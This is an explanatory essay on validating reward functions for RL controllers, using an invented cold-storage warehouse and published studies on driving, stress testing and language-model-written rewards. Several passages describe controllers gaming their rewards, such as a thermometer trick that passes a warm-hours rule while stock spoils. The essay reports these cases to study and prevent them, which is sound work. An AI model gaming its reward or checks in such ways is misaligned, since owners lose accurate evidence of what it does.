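The survey covered research prototypes from 2021 or earlier, so it isn't direct evidence about cars now on the road. It is still a good reason to calculate how a reward ranks different outcomes. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the published behaviour, and suggest that trial and error had already removed them. Most of the rewards still gave a crash a higher score than staying parked, even though the researchers had tuned them until the cars drove acceptably.

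### Indifference points

Few people need help to choose between a parked car and a certain crash. Real decisions more often involve a safe option and a gamble, and every reward function implies a choice between those too. Let B be the safe option, C the gamble's good result and A its bad result. If C happens with probability *p*, then the reward function rates the gamble and the safe option as equal when:

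$$G(B)=p\,G(C)+(1-p)\,G(A)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

Here *G* is the return of a run, and this value of *p* is the indifference point. The formula assumes that the controller maximises the average return, so another risk measure would give a different indifference point.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses an example in which a car gets a return of 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. The indifference point, the probability of arriving at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, is (0 + 50)/(10 + 50), or 5/6. Driving therefore has the higher expected return whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six, even though the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for a successful trip. For that threshold to be one crash in a million trips, the return for a crash would have to be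 almost −10 million.

Knox and colleagues turn the indifference point into a distance that people can judge:

$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times d$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, the 0.5 is the half-finished trip that ends in the crash, and *d* is the length of a trip. Under the example reward, a crash every 55 km is acceptable for trips of 10 km.

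All nine driving rewards score driving above staying parked even when the car crashes more often than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Seven of them score even a crash above staying parked, so they set no limit on the crash rate. The strictest of the nine still allows a crash rate 2,000 times the drunk teenager's. The estimate for the teenager is rough because it multiplies the collision rate for that age group by 37, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. A fairer objection is that one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

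Engineers may choose a small crash penalty because, with a large one, a controller that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the task should determine the acceptable risk, regardless of how well the current controller drives. Engineers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In the second case, they should calculate the indifference point from the final penalty.

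In the invented warehouse, suppose a safe week costs $1,000 and a week close to the temperature limit costs $600. If the gamble of running close to the limit goes wrong, the store spends five hours at −11 °C and the stock spoils. The first reward scores that week at −$4,600, so its indifference point is a 3,600/4,000, or 0.9, probability that the gamble succeeds. A controller that maximizes this reward would take the gamble even if the stock spoiled in almost one week in ten, or about five times a year.

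If the engineers repair the reward so that the bad week counts as −$400,000, the accepted odds fall to about one week in 1,000, or 5% a year. The quality manager signed a statement allowing 1% a year. To match that limit, the bad week would have to count as about −$2.1 million, five times the value of the stock. The board has to decide whether it agrees with the manager's odds or with the market price.

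Raising the charge also gives the intended risk limit for only one size of saving. If running close to the limit saved $4,000 a week instead of $400, the same $2.1 million charge would allow a yearly risk of nearly 10%. If the manager wants the risk kept to 1% whatever the saving, a chance constraint expresses that better than any charge.

### One score for a whole ranking

An owner who has ranked several weeks will want to know how well the reward agrees overall. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* offers a measure of this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The engineers take every pair of runs that the owner has compared and check which one the reward prefers. The score is:

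$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the owner's and the reward's rankings put in the same order, and *Q* the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y*₀ the number tied only in the owner's. The score runs from −1, when the two rankings are exact opposites, to 1, when they are the same. The formula is Kendall's tau-b.

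Suppose the board of the invented warehouse ranks four weeks in the order shown here, best first. The first reward is the original one. The second adds a $400,000 penalty for lost stock and a $30 bonus for each hour below −20 °C.

| Week | What happened | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stock sound, $900 of electricity | −900 | −900 |
| B | Stock sound, $940 of electricity, 10 needless hours below −20 °C | −940 | −640 |
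| C | Price spike, stock sound, $5,500 of electricity | −5,500 | −5,500 |
| D | Price spike, $700 of electricity, five hours at −11 °C, stock lost | −4,700 | −404,700 |

The four weeks form six pairs. The first reward orders five of them as the board does and reverses C and D, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The second reward reverses only A and B, so its score is also 0.67.

One of these mistakes wastes $40 of electricity and the other loses $400,000 of stock, but the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. The owners should therefore never approve a reward on the coefficient alone. They can mark in advance the pairs that the reward must get right, reject any reward that reverses one of them, and use the coefficient to compare the rewards that remain.

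Ties need the same care. If a reward agrees with the owner on five pairs but rates the sixth as equal because it has no term for wear on a $60,000 compressor, it still gets a high score of 5/√30, or 0.91.

The coefficient needs only the owner's judgements, not a correct reward to compare with. It also stays the same when engineers multiply the whole reward by a positive number or, for endless runs from the same starting conditions, add potential-based shaping. The owner can rank gambles as well as single runs. In the driving example, a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people wouldn't.

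The runs have to differ enough to reveal a fault. In the hunger game from Booth and colleagues' study, scores based on 12 varied runs closely tracked scores based on 1,200. This is encouraging because a busy manager will rank only about 12. But that game has no rare disasters. Twelve ordinary weeks from the invented warehouse's records would include no spoiled stock, so the engineers have to add weeks that do.

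### Whether the score helps engineers

Two small studies tested whether the coefficient helps people who build rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports one in which 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the hunger game. Each participant worked under three conditions: with the rewards alone, with the score added, and with both the score and a chart of the two rankings. A choice counted as successful if controllers trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other.

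With the rewards alone, participants succeeded 65% of the time, and over half did no better than chance. The success rate rose to 93% when they also had the score, and to 95% when they had both the score and the chart. Participants also reported less mental effort. Most preferred the version with the chart, and one said it showed exactly which runs the reward ranked differently. This supports looking at the reversed pairs as well as the overall score.

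The researchers simulated the expert in this study. They produced its ranking from the game's own measure of success, then judged the participants' choices by the same measure, so the score gave participants information about the answer. A manager's ranking would be less consistent, and the study did not count the time a manager would need to produce it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners had to choose eight weights for a reward that would land a simulated spacecraft between two flags. All could watch 15 pairs of video clips, see which clip the expert preferred, and read the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. The researchers then trained controllers on each participant's final reward.

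Controllers from the group that had the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the other group. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the *p*-value was 0.042. The second group would have exactly this average and standard error if one participant had always succeeded and the other four had always failed, so one or two people could have changed the result. The expert was one of the researchers, but did judge real clips by eye.

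The score saved little work, as participants who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also turned the coefficient into a smooth function that a computer can maximise directly. For each pair, this function levels off as the difference in return grows, so one badly wrong answer from an owner can't dominate the result. But, as with the coefficient, losing the stock counts for about as much as any other mistake.

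### Distances between two rewards

If the engineers already have a reward they trust, they can compare a new one with it directly. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance for this called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards by replacing each reward *R* with:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

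*S*, *A* and *S′* are states and actions drawn at random and independently of each other. If shaping raises the potential of state *s*, it lowers the reward for leaving *s*, but the term −*R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) rises by the same amount and cancels the change. The other terms cancel the effect of shaping on the next state and any constant added to every reward.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

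$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that always have the same best policies and 1 for exact opposites. *STARC* (2023) shows that scaling both adjusted rewards to the same size and halving the gap between them gives the same number.

Unlike the coefficient, EPIC responds to the size of a mistake. Suppose the invented warehouse's hourly energy cost has a standard deviation of $10, and one sampled hour in 10,000 contains a loss of stock. Two rewards are identical except that only one charges $400,000 for that loss. Leaving shaping aside, their correlation is about 0.0025 and their EPIC distance is about 0.71. If the sample contains no loss of stock, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, so the result depends on whether the engineers included hours in which stock was lost.

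Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If π*_A and π*_B are the best policies for rewards *A* and *B*, then:

$$G_A(\pi^*_A)-G_A(\pi^*_B)\le\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

*K* is larger when the sample under-represents situations that these policies reach, and ‖*R*_A‖₂ measures the typical size of reward *A*. The limit is very loose for a long horizon. With γ = 0.9999, *K* = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the limit on the loss is 16,000 times the typical hourly reward.

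Drawing states independently also produces impossible transitions, such as a store that goes from −20 °C to +10 °C in one hour. A handwritten formula gives a sensible number for such a transition, but a neural network that has learned its reward from data may give any number. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, compare this to using such a network to score a household robot that teleports across a room.

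An alternative to EPIC, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of the process, so nearly all the transitions it uses could really happen. In simulations of several agents moving around and of a robot arm, DARD was much better than EPIC at predicting the performance of controllers trained on learned rewards. However, the engineers need a good model of the process, and the comparison may not hold if the process changes. For the invented warehouse's handwritten reward, EPIC is good enough.

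The larger problem is that a trusted reward rarely exists outside benchmarks, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest comparing rewards built by different methods and looking for clusters, because several methods are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. That works only if the methods don't share a mistake. If three engineers at the invented warehouse each write a reward and all leave out the compressor, their rewards may still cluster tightly.

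These distances are more useful for checking revisions. A distance near 0 between the reward the board approved and next year's version suggests that the engineers have only rescaled or reshaped it, provided that the sample includes the rare events.

### A short exam

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, instead look for the smallest set of questions that settles whether a machine's reward is acceptable. They assume that the person's and the machine's rewards are weighted sums of the same known quantities, such as dollars of electricity and degree-hours. Each answer about which of two runs is better then rules out some possible weights.

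Suppose the quality manager at the invented warehouse would pay $300 to avoid 2 degree-hours of warmth but wouldn't pay $500. The charge per degree-hour that reflects the manager's judgement is then between $150 and $250, and so is the charge in any reward that matches both answers. If every charge in that range leads to a policy that the manager would also call best, these two questions are enough to check the reward.

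Brown and colleagues show how to calculate such a set of questions and remove the redundant ones. In a small grid where a robot has to cross an island without entering the water, two questions are enough. The first is whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to continuing to walk on land, and the second is whether it prefers walking on land to walking in water. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, one set of six questions correctly classified every reward the researchers tried. When real people supplied the preferences in a pilot, the classification was right 72% of the time.

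The exam can't detect an outcome that isn't on the list of quantities. If the list contains only electricity and degree-hours, no question can cover lost stock, and the first reward of the invented warehouse could get full marks. Brown and colleagues note that the quantities can be arbitrarily complex, so the list could include the loss of the stock, but somebody has to think of including it. They also assume that the machine chooses the best actions for its own reward, which isn't true of a controller that learned the wrong policy from the right reward.

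### Asking about weeks that never happened

The owners of the invented warehouse have no real week with spoiled stock to look at. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a way to ask about outcomes without running the process. First, the stakeholder and the facilitator, both played by language models, have a conversation that produces a short list of measurable features and a plausible range for each. For the warehouse, the features might be the electricity bill, the longest warm spell and the number of compressor starts.

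Software then draws values at random from those ranges. Each set of values is an imagined trajectory, described only by its totals. The software shows two trajectories at a time, asks which is better, and looks for weights that fit all the answers so far. The two differ in at most two features, which keeps the questions easy. To learn quickly, the software picks a pair for which the weights that still fit the earlier answers give the most conflicting rankings. The quality manager might have to choose between a $5,500 bill with no warm hours and a $700 bill with a five-hour warm spell.

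The researchers tested the method in the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations that Pan and colleagues used, with two objectives in each. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the resulting rewards with the true ones. For insulin dosing with health as the priority, the reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. The new method's reward scored 0.85 when another language model answered the questions from the same description. The gains were small where direct writing already worked well. For maximising traffic speed, for example, the score rose from 0.94 to 0.95. For the other traffic objective, the new method did worse than direct writing when both used the realistic description.

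No person answered a question in any of these tests. In one version a language model chose between the imagined trajectories, and in another the researchers calculated the answers from the true reward, 1,000 or 2,000 for each reward. Few managers would answer that many questions. The researchers also say they don't know whether people can reason sensibly about combinations of totals that may be physically impossible. They didn't train controllers on the learned rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computation, so the results show how well the rankings agree but not whether a controller would behave well.

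The method also depends on its list of features. Its reward is a weighted sum, so a feature for the length of the longest warm spell gives the fifth hour the same weight as the fourth, although only the fifth spoils the stock. Answering more questions cannot correct this unless the opening conversation produces a separate feature for lost stock. It would therefore be sensible for the outcome owners to check the list before anyone answers a question.

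### What a stated preference reveals

All these methods rely on owners saying which of two things they prefer, except comparison with a reward that is already trusted. Whether their answers reveal what they want depends on what they considered when choosing. Most methods that learn a reward from preferences assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to pick the clip with the larger total, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip begins and ends.

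Suppose the quality manager at the invented warehouse watches two clips from a hot day, both running from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. In the first, the cooling is off and the store warms from −18 °C to −16 °C, for a partial return of $0. In the second, the compressor cools the store from −16 °C to −18 °C using $60 of electricity, for a partial return of −$60. She prefers the second clip because a store at −16 °C at 4 p.m. will lose its stock under the evening power limit. A program that assumes she is comparing partial returns would conclude that she prefers to spend more on electricity.

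Their alternative assumes that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions, which the researchers call its regret. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t}r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

*V*\* is the highest return achievable from a state onwards. The $60 clip has zero regret because full cooling was the best available decision. The free clip has a regret of about $399,000 if the owner can expect, at best, to lose $400,000 after it, and the rest of a normal week costs $1,000.

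The researchers tested which account fits people better by teaching participants a delivery game with rewards in dollars and asking them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made, so regret still leaves most of what people chose unexplained.

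A second result is that a ranking of outcomes can't always show which risks are worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Everyone ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. That ranking is the same whether the win is worth 11, which makes the gamble better than the safe action on average, or 9, which makes it worse. Even with infinitely many consistent answers about outcomes, we couldn't determine which case is true. The owners of the invented warehouse therefore need to rank gambles with stated odds as well as finished weeks.

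Comparing clips of equal length can similarly miss errors in the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes both clips' totals equally, so the preferences stay the same. But if the controller can choose when to finish a task, this change can produce survival bias, where the controller prolongs the task to collect more reward. Showing whole runs of different lengths avoids this.

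The wording of the question matters too. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its result, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) investigates this possibility, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the effects of mistakenly treating judgements about decisions as rewards. Steering people towards the kind of answer a program is designed to use is reasonable if it clarifies the question, but it shouldn't change what they say they value.

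Suppose the controller at the invented warehouse turned off the cooling on a hot afternoon to save $300, and by luck a thunderstorm cooled the building in time. In another week, it kept the building properly cooled, at a cost of $300. If an engineer asks the quality manager which week turned out better, she may well pick the cheaper one. But if asked which decision she would want the controller to make every time the forecast looks like that, she will probably choose to run the cooling. The engineers need this second answer for the reward.

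## Adversarial scenarios and what the trained controller reveals

Owners can judge only the weeks that someone thinks to describe. In the hypothetical warehouse, the quality manager would have rejected a week in which the controller let the alarm ring six times a day to get free cooling, but nobody would have asked her about it because nobody had imagined it. Engineers therefore also need adversarial scenarios, which are situations they choose because the specification is likely to differ from the owners' intent.

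Owners can write adversarial scenarios from past incidents. Software can search a simulator for failures, or pick out situations where several plausible rewards would lead to different behaviour. Engineers can also train or script controllers that score well in ways nobody wants.

### Scenarios from past incidents

Suppose a truck broke down in the invented warehouse's loading bay three summers ago and held the door open from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. on a hot day. Staff moved the pallets away from the door, and the stock survived. To turn this into a scenario, the quality manager records the state of the store at 1 p.m. and what went wrong. She leaves out what the staff did, since they may not be there next time.

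She then writes down which results she would accept, before anyone shows her a run, so that she doesn't lower her standard after seeing a run that looks reasonable. The engineers simulate the afternoon with the learned controller running, and then make it worse with a hotter day, a third hour with the door open or a dead sensor. Near misses also make good scenarios, and most sites have more of them than losses.

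This takes little effort and uses knowledge that the engineers lack. But every incident in the records happened under the old thermostat, which never tried to save money. The records therefore contain no examples of harmful ways to save money, which are the main new danger with a learned controller. Nobody seems to have measured how many specification faults such scenarios catch. The closest published work is *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), which combines experts' knowledge of critical states with an automated search.

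### Searching a simulator for failures

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes three tasks for such a search. Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failures, and failure probability estimation works out how often the system will fail. All three can treat the controller as a black box, which suits neural networks.

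A common way to falsify a rule is to minimise its margin. Software proposes a sequence of disturbances, such as weather, prices and equipment faults, and the simulator runs the controller through them. The software then adjusts the disturbances to shrink the margin until it is negative, which means the controller has broken the rule. The margin for the four-hour rule, in degrees, would work for this.

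Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failure can almost always be reached. An oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the collision. They therefore look for the most likely path to a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_T}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in } E$$

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, *p* is its probability in state *s*ₜ, and *E* is the set of states that count as failures. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm can do the search. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the algorithm picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The simulator then returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred, and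 the algorithm uses both to choose better disturbances.

In the invented warehouse's simulator, one day in 20 is hot, and staff leave the door open on one day in 50. Either alone is harmless, but together they spoil the stock. A day-long power cut, which has a probability of 1 in 5,000 (natural log −8.5), also spoils it. If heat and an open door are independent, they occur together with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (natural log −6.9). Adaptive stress testing should return this combination because it is the more likely failure, and the owners can prevent it with a $200 door closer. A search for the lowest margin would return the power cut, because that is when the store gets warmest.

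The search also needs a penalty for runs that end without a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the standard penalty is how far the run was from failing. Suppose the warehouse's engineers subtract one point for each additional warm hour it would take to spoil the stock. An ordinary day is five hours short of spoilage and has a log probability of about −0.07, so it scores about −5.07. That is higher than the −6.9 for the hot day with the open door, so the search settles on ordinary days. A penalty of ten points an hour would fix this.

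The stress test is a learned policy with a handwritten reward, so it can have the same kind of fault it is meant to find. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a search rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. They used Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm, on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. Go-Explore found failures without a hint about the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods couldn't solve.

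Lee and colleagues used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two and three aircraft and reported them to the developers. They also ran a differential version, which searches two simulators in parallel for events that cause the new system to fail but not the old one.

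A differential search works well for the invented warehouse, with the old thermostat as the baseline. The search excludes the power cut, because the stock would spoil under either system, and focuses on losses that installing the controller would cause.

These tests check the owners' intent only if the owners define failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) puts defining the safety properties before choosing an algorithm. If the engineers just copy the specification's limits into *E*, the search is verification, because it can only show that the controller breaks its written rules. For validation, they should take *E* from the unacceptable results in the owners' signed statements and add measures outside the reward, such as the temperature by the loading door.

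### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the reward itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. In symbols, the probability that she writes the weights *w̃* when her true weights are *w*\* is:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

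*M̃* stands for the situations she had in mind, and π for the behaviour that the written reward produces in them. φ(ξ) lists the totals for a trajectory ξ, such as dollars of electricity and degree-hours. The expectation measures how good the behaviour in π is by her true standard. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

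If two possible true rewards would lead to the same behaviour in *M̃*, the designer's choice of one is no evidence against the other.

The engineers at the invented warehouse wrote their first reward with ordinary weeks in mind, when the store never stays warm for five hours. A reward that also subtracts $400,000 for lost stock would produce the same behaviour in those weeks, so both remain plausible. In the week of the price spike, keeping the store cold scores −$5,500 under both rewards, while letting it warm up scores −$4,700 under the first and −$404,700 under the second. A controller that maximises its worst score across the two keeps the store cold, even though letting the stock spoil scores higher under the reward it received.

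Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on grid maps. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target while avoiding grass, based on a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The researchers then put the robot on maps with 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that followed the reward as written often drove through the lava, while one that planned for the worst plausible reward mostly avoided it. Planning for the worst case worked even when the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It worked much less well when the reward depended on software that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the method then had to use a weighted sum of the original 50 numbers to explain behaviour planned on the sorted squares.

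The researchers acknowledge that the cautious robot also avoids good things its designer never mentioned, such as a giant pot of gold. The inference requires a candidate reward close to the true one, so if nobody includes a penalty for lost stock, the controller has no reason to be careful about it. The inference also treats the designer's mistakes as random, whereas a team that forgets the compressor tends to forget it every time. The researchers tested the method without human designers and suggested asking the designer follow-up questions.

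### Situations where plausible rewards disagree

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) took up that suggestion in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, with an example about buying flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the software picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that she left out her dislike of overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't recover that dislike, because her reward shows only which flight was best.

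Their method has her choose between two rewards, each of which would lead the software to buy a flight she doesn't want: an $8 daytime flight or a $6 overnight one. She picks the first, and the software learns something it could not have learned from her favourite flight. With simulated designers, as few as five small questions of this kind, even chosen at random, led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design.

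He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, choose the situation instead. The designer writes a reward, and the software uses inverse reward design to work out which true rewards it leaves plausible. It then proposes the situation *M* that should narrow them down most:

$$I(M)=H[w]-\mathbb{E}\big[H[w\mid\text{the designer's answer for }M]\big]$$

*H* is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the software's estimate of the weights *w*. The designer looks at what her reward does in the proposed situation and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

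For the invented warehouse, take four equally plausible rewards: the first one as written, the same with a charge for lost stock, the same with a charge for compressor wear, and the same with both. The best behaviour under each might be:

| Situation | As written | With stock | With compressor | With both | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat wave, ordinary prices | Keep cold | Keep cold | Keep cold | Keep cold | 0 bits |
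| Price spike, new compressor | Let it warm | Keep cold | Let it warm | Keep cold | 1 bit |
| Ordinary day, worn compressor | Many starts | Many starts | Few starts | Few starts | 1 bit |

The owners would learn nothing about the reward from the heat wave, even though it looks like the hardest test. Together, the other two situations are enough to identify which of the four rewards the owners want.

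He and Dragan found the same pattern in a driving simulator, where a car has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than picking situations at random or picking those where the obstacles were closest. One situation it proposed was a rather empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

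They then recruited 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features and then designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods. Nobody knew the true reward, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria: driving too fast, driving too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations on average in situations the designers hadn't seen.

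That is encouraging, but He and Dragan show the counts only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The criteria also miss some bad driving, such as tailgating. The experts gave their highest edge-case ratings to several proposed situations where the car broke none of the seven criteria, including some where it narrowly avoided a collision. He and Dragan use this to argue against simply searching for violations, a practice they describe as common in industry. I think the two approaches are complementary, since a search for violations can find a failure that no plausible reward on the list would predict.

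### Controllers that score well in unwanted ways

Often the quickest way to attack a reward is to write a short script that behaves in a way the owners would reject, run it in the simulator and add up the return. Because the script isn't trained, a high score must come from the reward rather than from training.

Version 2 of the invented warehouse's reward charges for all energy, lost stock and compressor failures, but a script can still exploit it if the thermometer is beside the cooling unit. The script lets the store warm to −12 °C for four hourly readings, cools hard until the thermometer shows −15.1 °C for one reading, and repeats. The count of warm hours never passes four, and the compressor starts only once every five hours. Electricity costs $700 a week instead of $1,000, so the script outscores a good week by $300. But the pallets by the loading door spoil because they never get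 below −15 °C.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 benchmark, used two scripts for the same purpose. The scripts, which hopped backwards or rocked in place, scored about as well as the nine learned policies that the raters had judged unnatural.

Engineers can't anticipate every way a controller might exploit the reward, so they should also train some controllers solely to find exploits. These can train for longer than the controller they plan to install and use different algorithms. They can also be larger, since Pan and colleagues saw some faults appear only in larger networks. The engineers then check the highest-scoring runs for bad values on measures outside the reward.

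Such attacks matter more now that language models write reward functions. In the benchmark's main comparison, the language model Claude Opus 5 received a description of a robot's task and information about its software environment, but not the reward supplied with the task. Over five rounds, the model wrote candidate rewards, eight per round in most methods, and the software trained a policy on each and gave the model feedback on the results. Some methods picked the winner by a score from the benchmark, and others asked a model to judge 20 still frames from each run.

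In some development runs, a check before training required each candidate reward to score an expert demonstration higher than random movements. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Random movements are too easy to beat for this check to reveal much, and a script that games the task would be a better comparison.

The researchers also used the EPIC distance to compare the best reward from each round with the task's original reward. On robot-arm tasks, the distance rose slightly over five rounds for every method they measured, and it hardly predicted how well the policies performed. More rounds of tuning can therefore improve the score without bringing the reward closer to the original.

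Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of the trained policies for whether the robot had completed its task. The rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's scores was 0.78 for Meta-World, a set of simple robot-arm tasks. It was 0.36 for Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a patient, and 0.26 for HumanoidBench, the walking and crawling tasks.

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, scores averaged 0.33 and human ratings only 0.10, because the reward credited upright forward movement that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling. On Assistax, scores averaged 0.24 and human ratings 0.45. The arm reached the patient and held a sensible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. A low correlation therefore isn't enough to tell whether the score or the rater is wrong.

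Both raters had helped write the paper and knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether the robot had completed a task (0.83) but less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). I wouldn't rely on the exact correlations, but two raters are enough to identify a failure as obvious as hopping backwards instead of walking.

### Whether the reward or the training is at fault

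To find out what to repair when a trained controller does something bad, engineers can compare the return of the bad run with that of a run the owners prefer. But two whole runs usually differ in several ways, and the effect of one difference on the return can hide the effect of another. Knox and colleagues suggest a more careful version, in which the engineer edits the bad run as little as possible to remove the fault and compares the returns before and after. If the original run scores higher than the edited one, the reward probably has a loophole.

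Suppose the controller at the hypothetical warehouse has two faults in the same week. It uses the thermometer trick one day, which saves $40, and cools the store needlessly at night, which wastes $200.

| Run | Return under version 2 |
|---|---|
| The controller's week, with both faults | −$1,160 |
| The same week without the thermometer trick | −$1,200 |
| The same week without the needless cooling | −$960 |
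| The week the owners prefer, with neither fault | −$1,000 |

The preferred week scores higher than the controller's, which the simple test counts as a training failure. But removing only the trick lowers the return by $40, so the reward encourages the trick. Removing only the needless cooling raises the return by $200, so the reward correctly discourages the cooling, and training failed to eliminate it. Training the controller for longer without changing the reward would probably stop it from wasting electricity at night but lead it to use the trick every day.

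The edit has to be physically possible, so the engineers should change the controller's actions and rerun the simulator from that point with the same weather, prices and faults. The later temperatures will then follow from the change. They should use the discount factor and horizon from training, because a harm that the reward penalizes correctly can still barely affect the return if it happens late. If chance strongly affects the results, they need to average over many pairs of runs. If the two returns are equal, the reward does not distinguish between the runs, most likely because it leaves out the outcome that makes one of them worse.

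Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the learner for correctly optimising a flawed objective. Their objection is fair for the trick in the table but not for the needless cooling.

### What videos and simulators leave out

Video of the robot pressing on a patient's arm doesn't show that the force exceeded 3 kilonewtons, but the policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for the patient's preferences. Reviewers therefore need a second measurement alongside video, such as contact force for a robot or pallet temperature for a cold store.

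Slow harms are also hard to see. The benchmark's runs last at most 1,000 steps, and a judge that sees 20 frames of a run is unlikely to notice a worn joint. A video of the hypothetical warehouse would not show whether the compressor had ten days or ten years left.

Replacing human viewers with a model doesn't solve this. On low-scoring policies, the model that judged the benchmark's videos was about as close to the official scores as the human raters. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. The model was therefore least reliable for choosing between the best candidates, which is when engineers would most want to use it.

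An automated search doesn't need a person to spot failures, but it can find only those that its simulator can produce and its failure test can detect. If the invented warehouse's simulator gives the whole store one temperature, the thermometer trick cools every simulated pallet to −15.1 °C, and no search will find spoiled stock by the door. If the simulator models the door area but the failure test reads only the thermometer, the stock spoils in the simulation and the search reports no failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists both kinds of improvement as future work: more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians, and a tighter definition of the events to look for.

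Lee and colleagues note that falsification generally can't prove the absence of failures, even within the simulator. Longer searches also can't find harms that the simulator leaves out. The hazard analysis at the invented warehouse showed that hard cooling could hurt the people loading trucks, and a simulator with no people in it can't produce that accident. The engineers should therefore do the hazard analysis first and use it to decide what the simulator has to contain.

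## Deciding whether to deploy

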